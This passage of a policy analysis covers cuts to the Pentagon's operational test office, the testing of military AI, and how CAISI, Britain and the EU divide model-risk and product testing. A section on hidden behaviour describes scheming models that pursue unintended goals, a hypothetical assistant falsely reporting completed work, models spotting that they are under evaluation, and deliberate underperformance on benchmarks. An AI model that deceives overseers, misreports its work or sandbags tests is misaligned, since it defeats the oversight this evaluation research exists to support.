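|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
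| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Half of the positions had therefore survived or been restored by January, but the losses varied widely between groups. Cyber assessment was almost back to its earlier size, while the group covering land weapons had lost 14 of its 19 positions.

These are positions, some of which may have been vacant, and other sources give different totals for the office before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO briefing slides that list 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. Military Times reported in May 2025 that 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there. The counts may differ because the office also used civilians employed by the armed services, whom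 Hegseth sent back. By any of these counts, the order cut the civilian staff by more than half.

The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists the reasons GAO found: some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. An office that has just lost most of its staff has an incentive to decide that programmes no longer need oversight, but the published figures do not show how many left the list for each reason.

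The shorter list did not fully make up for the smaller staff. The office had about three programmes for each civilian position before the order and nearly four in January 2026. It would have had almost six with the old list. These figures exclude the contractors, who did much of the technical analysis.

Staff who follow individual weapons told GAO that they were now covering more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. When work stopped on a support contract, they lost access to test data for about two months. They also had less of the secure space needed for work on classified weapons. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes.

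The office had also lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. Their rank had helped when dealing with the officers who buy weapons, and they had provided continuity when Directors and administrations changed. More junior staff took on the deputies' duties in addition to their own.

Another weakness is that the office oversees few of the programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that lets the Pentagon develop and field equipment without many of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to watch more of these programmes, yet by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. Staff feared that the services could choose the fast route to avoid operational tests. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

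The evidence that the cuts caused harm is limited. GAO relied heavily on the accounts of the office's staff, who had reason to dislike the cuts, and it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed. But little more than a year had passed, and weapons take much longer to move from testing into service. The staff mainly warned about "undocumented" shortfalls, and a smaller office would also be less likely to document them.

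### How Congress responded

The defence act of December 2025 required the Secretary to request enough money for the office. According to Counsel Stack, it also barred the Secretary until 30 September 2027 from closing, moving or weakening seven of the office's programmes. They include the Cyber Assessment Program and the Center for Countermeasures, which studies how adversaries might defeat American weapons. To exempt one of the seven, the Secretary must act through the Director, send Congress a plan and wait 30 days. If the seven programmes keep their funding, the Pentagon will find it harder to save $300 million.

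A separate spending act came with an instruction to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not sent that report by May 2026.

In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, sent Hegseth a letter with 26 questions (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They asked who calculated the savings, how far the staff cuts had shortened the oversight list, and whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes to remove. They also cited a Pentagon admission that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and to reply by 26 August.

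They also had a new complaint, that by 31 July the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the dispute. According to POGO, the Pentagon said it removed the reports to strengthen operational security. POGO found that the files were still on the site in mid-August, without links to them, and then posted its own copies.

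The law may not settle this argument, because the U.S. Code requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report, free of restrictions on sharing, but does not require the Pentagon to put that version online. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to have it. Publication matters because the office cannot veto a purchase. LaPlante said the office's influence depends on the annual report, which journalists cover and Congress then reads.

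The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that Congress was still working on the next year's defence bill that July. The House version, as listed by Bill Sponsor, has a section headed "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation". GAO had described the loss of these posts.

### Legal independence without capacity

In 1999 the Secretary of Defense could abolish the developmental test office because no law required it to exist. Hegseth could not abolish the operational test office, which the law did require, but the law did not fix its size. It entitled the Director to "sufficient professional staff" but gave no number and no way to settle a dispute about what was sufficient. The separate budget statement shows Congress what the President wants to spend on the office but does not guarantee any amount.

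Hegseth also treated the office's legal duties as an upper limit on its work. He told it to perform its "core statutory function", which put at risk any useful work that Congress had not listed. Zacharias acknowledged that the office did a good deal of such work, including introducing the services to new testing methods that they lacked the staff to explore. The rule that a President must explain a Director's removal to Congress offered little protection because the office had only an acting head.

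The new duty to request enough money has the same weakness as the old promise of enough staff, because the Secretary who made the cuts also decides what to request. The temporary protection for the seven programmes is stronger, because Congress can check whether a named programme still exists and has 30 days to object before any change to it. A minimum number of staff would be just as easy to check, though it could preserve posts that nobody needs. A waiting period before large cuts would avoid that problem and give Congress more warning than the seven days in Hegseth's order.

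Keeping the two test offices apart had one benefit in 2025, because the order covered only the operational office. A cut to a merged office could have weakened both kinds of testing. A merged office, being larger, might have been harder to cut, but the board did not consider that possibility in its study.

An AI law could leave the same gap. Suppose it gives the cyberattack evaluators their own agency and the right to examine any model before release, but lets a minister decide how many people they employ. If the minister leaves them with five specialists for thirty new models a year, they will have to examine each one superficially or skip some. They might be better off sharing an agency with the fitness testers if the law reserved enough money and staff for each group.

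## Military AI under the two-stage test system

In December 2024, five months before Hegseth cut its staff, the operational test office issued a manual on testing military systems that contain AI. The developmental test office published a guidebook on the same subject in February 2025. Pentagon manuals state what the department requires, while guidebooks give practical advice, according to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. Both documents keep the two-stage sequence but provide for further testing after a system is approved for service.

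### What developmental testers do

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals mainly with machine learning, in which a model learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppose the army orders software that finds trucks in aerial photographs. Before anyone trains a model, testers judge whether enough suitable photographs exist, whether the aircraft's computer can run the software, and whether soldiers could use it as planned. They also need the contract to give them rights to access the training photographs and the trained model, which standard clauses on "data" and "software" may not cover.

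Next they check that the data is labeled correctly, that the photographs cover the terrain and weather where the army expects to fight, and that nobody has tampered with them.

They then compare what the developers are training the model to achieve with what soldiers need. The guidebook gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only the share of attacks detected, training pushes the detector towards false alarms. Sampling once a minute, the detector would take 1,440 samples a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, soldiers would put on their masks unnecessarily about 14 times a day and would soon ignore the detector. At 0.05 per cent, there would be about five false alarms a week.

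Once the developers have trained a model, the testers measure its average and worst performance separately. Aircraft testers can take measurements at a few speeds and estimate the values in between, because they know from physics where an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. Testers usually have no comparable theory for a machine-learning model. The truck finder might work in sunshine and in rain but fail when the sun glares off a wet road. Testers therefore search for failures, using each result to choose the next test.

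Finally, they test the model inside the complete system, including whether an operator can notice unwanted behaviour and stop it. At a readiness review, reviewers then decide whether the system can enter its operational trial. They ask whether the model did anything unexpected, under what conditions and why. If the behaviour was harmful or nobody can explain it, they expect a detailed plan for avoiding it in the trial and stopping it if it recurs. A handover like this might have helped the Osprey's crews.

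The guidebook lists describing risk as one of the four purposes of developmental testing, which seems to support matching AI risk evaluation with that stage. But by risk it mostly means the chance that a system will fail in its mission or harm people by mistake, as when the truck finder takes a school bus for an army lorry. It does not cover a model that could help someone attack a hospital's network. It comes closest in a passage on generative AI. These models can do things nobody trained them to do, so testers may need to find out which other tasks a model does reliably. The guidebook leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions.

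### What operational testers add

The operational test office's rules, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), protect its judgement partly by controlling who sees the data.

| Data set | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it is learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the trained model in the same way for developers and testers | Yes |
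| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | No |

Developers who know the test photographs may tune a model until it does well on those photographs and little else. The independent set shares no items with the other sets and includes conditions missing from the training data. Operational testers withhold it from the developers and add to it over time. However, the programme keeps a small role in preparing the test data, because its manager helps to appoint a "trusted agent" who helps the testers build and maintain it.

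The testers judge the model as part of the whole system. They measure how often it does its assigned tasks, how often it does something else, and whether users can predict what it will do. They also evaluate safety, including the risk of misuse that could cause unnecessary harm. So both groups of testers examine risk as well as performance.

After the system enters service, operational testers help monitor it and, if a new version causes problems, help restore an earlier one. The programme manager must set criteria for when to repeat the operational tests. As issued in 2024, however, the manual does not apply to generative AI, because the office did not consider its procedures for testing generative AI mature enough. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command nonetheless used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting system,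 to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran.

### When a test result expires

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of its study for the Air Force, follows a hypothetical AI system through both stages. The committee assumed that the testers had all the data and equipment they needed, and the system passed. It then went to an operational unit that had neither the staff nor the equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify it. Yet the committee was certain that models in service would encounter conditions absent from their training data. Much of the necessary testing therefore has to take place after the traditional sequence ends.

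The committee also found that the operational test office had published no department-wide guidance on AI and that nobody had clearly defined where the developmental phase ends and the operational phase begins. The 2024 manual provided guidance for some kinds of AI. Defining the boundary between phases is harder because a retrained model is a new design that needs developmental checks, but it is also part of a system already in the field.

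Frequent updates can leave users with an untested model most of the time. Suppose users receive each version on the day it comes out, and testers begin a trial that day. If the trial takes *t* days and a new version arrives every *u* days, users have a tested version for a fraction 1 − *t*/*u* of the time. If *t* is at least *u*, they never have a tested version.

| New version every | Time with a tested version, 45-day trial | Time with a tested version, 5-day trial |
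|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 88% | 99% |
| 90 days | 50% | 94% |
| 60 days | 25% | 92% |
| 30 days | None | 83% |

The Pentagon could instead hold back each version until its trial ended. Users would then never have an untested model, but with monthly updates and a 45-day trial, a newer version would already exist by the time they received each one.

One remedy is to shorten the trials. The National Academies committee agreed with the operational test office that any substantial update to a mission- or safety-critical system should pass an operational test before fielding. It suggested a "mini-OT", which testers could run in a simulation, and expected most later versions to need less testing than earlier ones. A realistic simulation can take years to build, though, as the F-35 programme found. One company working on Maven had already helped to cut the time for evaluating a model from months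 to hours, but its methods measured only the model's accuracy in isolation, unlike an operational trial.

Since then, Pentagon policy has left testers less time. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Much of the 2024 manual is departmental policy, so the board may be able to waive those parts. Kane and Chaudhry think the 30-day rule will defeat its own purpose, because troops will avoid a model if nobody knows how it fails. They also warn that troops may trust a fluent model too much. Either could happen if users cannot tell when the model is reliable.

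A result can expire even if nobody updates the model. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, studied systems that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one such project, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. From a review of 240 documented testing practices, the researchers identified eight assumptions that agentic systems weaken:

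- Testers can define the range of possible behaviour, the inputs, and the system's connections to other systems.
- The system's behaviour is repeatable, its objectives are stable, and evidence about it stays current.
- Results for separate parts still hold when the parts work together.
- A human operator can supervise the system.

A planning assistant could pass its trial in May and, by July, have stored notes from 200 missions and come to favour a supply route that was safe in spring. Its version number would be the same, so a rule requiring new tests after each update would not apply. Mistakes can also accumulate over many steps. If an assistant gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and nothing corrects its errors, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

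Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but testers may be able to support narrower ones, such as claims about a mission with firm limits. Officials would have to keep renewing their approval, state when the evidence expires, and assign someone responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. Because the researchers worked from documented methods and illustrative scenarios, their paper identifies weak points in the reasoning from test results but does not measure how often agents fail in service. They left methods for assessing human supervision to later work.

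### Looking for hidden behaviour in both stages

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, October 2025) proposed using both stages to look for "scheming", in which a model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend while hiding its aims or abilities. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which specialises in such evaluations and so has an interest in governments requiring them.

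Under the proposal, developmental testers would first look for scheming in a controlled setting, where a misbehaving model can do little damage. Only models that seemed reliable and controllable enough would go on to operational testing, where testers would repeat the evaluations under realistic conditions, starting with unclassified information and low-stakes work such as automating documents. They would raise the stakes gradually and send any worrying behaviour back to the developmental stage for investigation.

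The two stages have complementary strengths. If a model misreports its work once in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 500 tasks has a 39 per cent chance of catching this at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), while 3,000 automated laboratory runs have a 95 per cent chance. But if the model misbehaves only when it has real work and access to other systems, the laboratory runs may never reveal it. The realistic trial may miss it too, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that models are becoming more aware of being evaluated.

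The proposal puts risk evaluation in both stages, as the table shows.

| Subject | Controlled tests | Realistic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Does the model behave deceptively in a laboratory? | Does it do so during real work? |
| Fitness for use | Does the system meet its specification? | Is it effective and suitable in the hands of typical users? |

The Pentagon's two test offices divide testing by stage (the table's columns). Giving AI risk evaluation and fitness-for-use testing to different bodies would divide it by type of test (the rows), and the risk body would then need to take part in the other body's trials. If the benefits office ran its month-long letter trial without risk evaluators, perhaps nobody would check whether the model had lied about its work. The two bodies could still share the trial and judge the results separately, as the Pentagon's evaluators do in integrated testing.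 The proposal is therefore an argument against running the two kinds of test separately, but not against giving the two bodies separate heads or budgets.

The second stage of testing matters less for dangerous-capability evaluation, because a later trial would add little to what evaluators learn on a practice network, unless the model hides its skill during the evaluation.

### Who owns a finding from the field?

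Suppose an army's AI supply assistant behaves properly in 10,000 laboratory runs, but during its operational trial it falsely reports to a sergeant that it has checked a warehouse count. The operational testers send the case back to the developmental testers, who cannot reproduce it. It may have been an ordinary error, or the behaviour may depend on something present only in the field. Pistillo and Stix assign work to stages and address their advice to whole agencies, so they do not settle which office decides whether the trial continues and when to close the case.

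Developmental testers are better placed to find the cause because they can repeat the task thousands of times and work closely with the developers. But they belong to the programme office, so if they could close the case, the programme could dismiss a complaint against itself. The operational testers saw the behaviour and are more independent, but may not have the skills or access to explain it. The developmental testers could investigate while the operational testers kept the case open until the assistant passed another realistic trial. Failure to reproduce the behaviour in a laboratory would not be enough to close the case.

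Sending findings back to developers also conflicts with keeping test data secret. To correct the supply assistant, its developers would need to know what it did. If they then trained it on that one case, it might pass a repeat of the same test without having become more honest. The operational testers would need new cases for the repeat trial, much as they keep adding to their independent data under the 2024 manual.

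A third Pentagon body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, might also claim the finding, because it oversees the responsible use of AI across the department. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommended that it define roles and responsibilities in the forum where officials discuss and resolve problems with responsible AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

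This body could be useful because a fault in a model may affect more than one programme. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and several could depend on the same commercial model. The two test offices mostly judge one programme at a time, so a finding about the army's supply assistant might not reach a navy programme built on the same model. The finding would also matter to a civilian benefits office using that model, but neither test office is responsible for civilian users.

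## One small American centre with both jobs: CAISI

CAISI evaluates new AI models for dangerous abilities and also helps federal agencies test whether AI tools suit their work. This brings it closer to having to warn a civilian benefits office about a faulty model, which neither of the Pentagon's test offices has to do. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about 3 per cent of what it approved for the Pentagon's operational testing in fiscal year 2025.

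### How the centre acquired both jobs

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a new purpose. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure, and would be the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested.

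The risk work depends on voluntary agreements. CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would hide. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

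These evaluations concentrate on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. According to NIST's December 2025 recruitment notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, cybersecurity evaluators measure how well a model finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. In biology and chemistry, evaluators test whether it can predict how molecules behave and design new ones.

The same notice advertised fitness-for-use work. CAISI wanted staff to measure how much AI raises people's productivity and to run field tests in which users compare AI systems in their real work. A month-long trial of AI letter drafting in a benefits office would fit that description.

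In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agency staff can try chatbots, coding tools and document summarisers before their agency decides what to buy. CAISI helps GSA and the agencies develop ways to evaluate AI systems' performance, security and function in users' own workflows, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The partners also planned guidelines for testing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

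CAISI runs risk evaluations itself, but in fitness-for-use testing on USAi it mainly supplies methods, and each agency decides whether a tool is good enough. CAISI therefore has less reason to defend a favourable verdict on a product than it would if it certified tools as fit for use.

### What the two jobs share

The strongest reason to keep the jobs together is that both need the same measurement skills. CAISI's specialists check whether a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures what it is supposed to, whether one AI model can reliably mark another's answers, and how uncertain a result is.

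Suppose caseworkers find mistakes in 3 of 100 letters, and in a separate evaluation the model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 100 attempts. The same formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 8.5 per cent for the true rate in each case.

But the two results have different consequences. The office can plan for a few bad letters by having someone check them. An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 78 per cent (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). That chance is about 40 per cent at the low end of the range and 99 per cent at the high end. One team of statisticians could serve both jobs, but different people would need to tell it how much precision each decision requires.

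CAISI's study of the Chinese model DeepSeek shows how much its two jobs can overlap. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the centre found the model weak in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Accuracy and cost matter mostly to a buyer, while poor security could affect anyone whose data passes through the model.

Shared access is of limited benefit because risk evaluators want a model without its safeguards, while caseworkers need to try the version they will use. A joint body might still learn early that a developer had added a filter. It could then advise the benefits office to repeat its trial, but only if its agreement with the developer allowed the risk staff to pass on the information.

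### Where the jobs pull apart

The fitness work has to be published so that agencies can use its testing guides. Risk evaluators need to keep more of their work secret, because publishing the exact attacks a model could carry out might help criminals choose which ones to try.

Some risk results may still be worth publishing. In a June 2026 letter, Republican senator Ted Budd argued that CAISI should work alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, and publish as much as it could (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wrote that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

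The two jobs also create different incentives about speed. At launch, GSA presented its USAi platform as a way to speed up AI adoption across government. Suppose CAISI's risk staff discovered that a model already popular on USAi would help an intruder break into hospitals. A public warning would embarrass the programme their colleagues support, and a director responsible for both jobs might prefer to delay it.

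A separate risk body would avoid that pressure but still face others. A company that disliked a report could withdraw from its voluntary agreement. Nine months before CAISI signed the agreement with GSA, Lutnick had also told it to enhance American innovation.

### The 2026 order on cyber evaluation

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a large part of AI risk evaluation to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities: the Treasury, the Department of War's NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

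The agencies develop the benchmarks, and the director of the NSA determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the process as the basis for compulsory licensing.

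The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST, when they designed the process. But the order does not name NIST among the bodies the NSA director is to consult about a particular model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to have a meaningful part in the reviews because so much of the government's expertise was there.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* account, based on unnamed sources, that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. According to its current NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI still leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber abilities.

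In 2026 the government divided cyber evaluation between a classified process and an unclassified one, and CAISI kept its work for GSA. The government therefore did not separate risk evaluation from fitness-for-use testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a different combination of jobs, in which the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. One candidate is the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already manages test data for the operational test office.

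Such centres do not depend on AI companies for money, which is an advantage. They would be less independent of the NSA, since they work under contract to its parent department. A further check would also use some of the 30 days, although the federation thinks the centres' existing staff and secure facilities would keep the cost manageable.

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy in early September. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News'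 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The two sides reached an agreement over the document request that month. But the administration later declined, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose. It is harder to justify keeping from the public which agency does what, or what happens after a model crosses the threshold.

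### No permanent director and fewer reports

CAISI had three heads within four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his own job. CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, when the Associated Press published an investigation that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

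The centre had also become less open. In June, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the new order into effect. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its AI Action Plan, had told the centre to study them.

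Some of CAISI's work on foreign models still reached the public, so ABC News's report in November that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. Khanna's letter cites a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI's page also has an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, published a week or so after the reported instruction.

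Publication was already limited before June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI could therefore evaluate an American company's model without having to publish the results.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The plan came from an unnamed White House official, who said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary. An unnamed Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

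The Associated Press heard something similar from two former officials, also anonymous, who said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Both current and former officials described such a change, so it probably happened in some form. Its terms are less certain and, if the arrangement is informal, may not be written down.

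Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Neither account includes an example of an altered finding, but the worry has some basis. Staff would answer to Cairncross, who had reportedly helped to stop their reports and whose office refused to release the framework documents.

### Could closeness to the White House help?

Others told the Associated Press that working near the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needed. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. That included its $10 million annual appropriation and part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which it had two years to spend. The appropriation alone was about an eighth of the budget of Britain's institute.

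CAISI's lack of influence was clearest when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. Yet Transformer found that the result depended mainly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, none of whom had to consider CAISI's evaluation. Officials who worked alongside those advisers might at least be heard before a decision was made.

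The Pentagon's history supports part of this argument. The Director of its operational test office has direct access to the Secretary of Defense, but Congress also receives the Director's weapons reports unaltered. CAISI's staff gained access to the White House but no comparable way to report to Congress or the public. A director with both could use the President's attention without depending entirely on the President's approval.

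### Would a separate risk body have fared better?

If Lutnick had created two centres inside the Commerce Department in 2025, one to evaluate dangerous abilities and one to help agencies choose AI tools, the risk centre would probably have had most of CAISI's troubles in 2026.

The White House could have removed the head of a separate centre just as easily. Burns's connection to Anthropic might have counted against him even more in a body that only judged AI companies' models. The officials who wanted to keep cyber findings from the public would have had the same reason to silence a separate centre, and could have given it the same informal reporting line. None of the reports connects these events with the USAi agreement.

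The NSA's classified evaluations have a different head and budget from the work on USAi, but this separation did not make them open. The framework around them is more secret than anything at CAISI. The comparison is rough and partly unfair, because an intelligence agency would keep much of its work secret under any arrangement.

The effect on funding is harder to judge. A joint body with $10 million can underfund one job to pay for the other, and neither the Associated Press nor Transformer reports how CAISI divides its money. Separate budgets would prevent this but duplicate some costs. If each centre had to spend $2 million on statisticians and computing that a joint centre could share, two centres with a total budget of $10 million would have $6 million left for tests, while a joint centre would have $8 million. At CAISI's size, losing a quarter of its testing money could do more harm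 than a conflict of interest that nobody has yet observed.

Separation might have done more for the fitness work. If officials tell a joint centre to stop publishing because its cyber findings are sensitive, they may also hold up a harmless guide to testing letter-writing software. There is no report that this happened to the guidance for USAi, but a separate fitness centre would have been less exposed to such an order and to the leadership turnover, which had more to do with the politics of AI risk.

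CAISI's conflict between promoting AI and reporting its dangers comes largely from its parent, the Department of Commerce, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Moving it to War would place it under one of the government's most eager AI customers. That department's strategy calls for adopting the newest models within 30 days of release. According to the Congressional Research Service, a June 2026 presidential memorandum also directed the national security agencies to make advanced models widely available to their staff.

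A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would keep both jobs at CAISI. It would establish the centre in law, authorise $20 million for it and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST. A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish, and Transformer expects it to attract staff who want a stable employer. But the operational test office also had a legal basis, and it lost most of its staff in 2025. To address the problems of 2026, the law would also have to protect the director from dismissal without explanation and give Congress the centre's findings before anyone at the White House could edit them.

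## Britain and the European Union: separate bodies for model risk and for products

CAISI does both jobs, but in Britain and the European Union one public body studies the dangers of advanced AI models and other organisations judge the products that contain them. Britain's public body, the AI Security Institute, has no legal powers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out this division in law and gives the EU's body, the AI Office, the power to demand access to a model and restrict its sale.

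Britain and the EU both assign models and products to separate bodies. This is not quite the same as separating risk evaluation from fitness-for-use testing, because much of the EU's product supervision also aims to prevent harm.

### The British institute's remit, money and access

Britain founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament in February 2025 that he was renaming it. He said it dealt with serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias or discrimination, which other parts of his department handled. The remit therefore covers a model that helps a fraudster deceive pensioners, but probably not a tool that unfairly rejects job applicants.

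The AI Security Institute occasionally comes close to fitness-for-use testing. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models raise productivity in common tasks. But the study was about models in general, and the institute does not choose products for government offices.

The institute has much more money than CAISI. Transformer's comparison implies that its budget is about $80 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026.

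Companies provide those models voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the loss of access at 17 days.

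The interruption was short, but a company could release a model in that time. Britain's separation of the two jobs made no difference, because a body that also tested products would have lost access in the same way.

The institute cannot approve or block a release either. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government could delay or prohibit a model if the institute considered it a serious risk for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In a written answer, Narayan did not name any power to do so. Narayan said AI should be regulated at the point of use, and gave the Procurement Act 2023 as an example of a law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. A supplier excluded under that law could still sell the same model to other customers.

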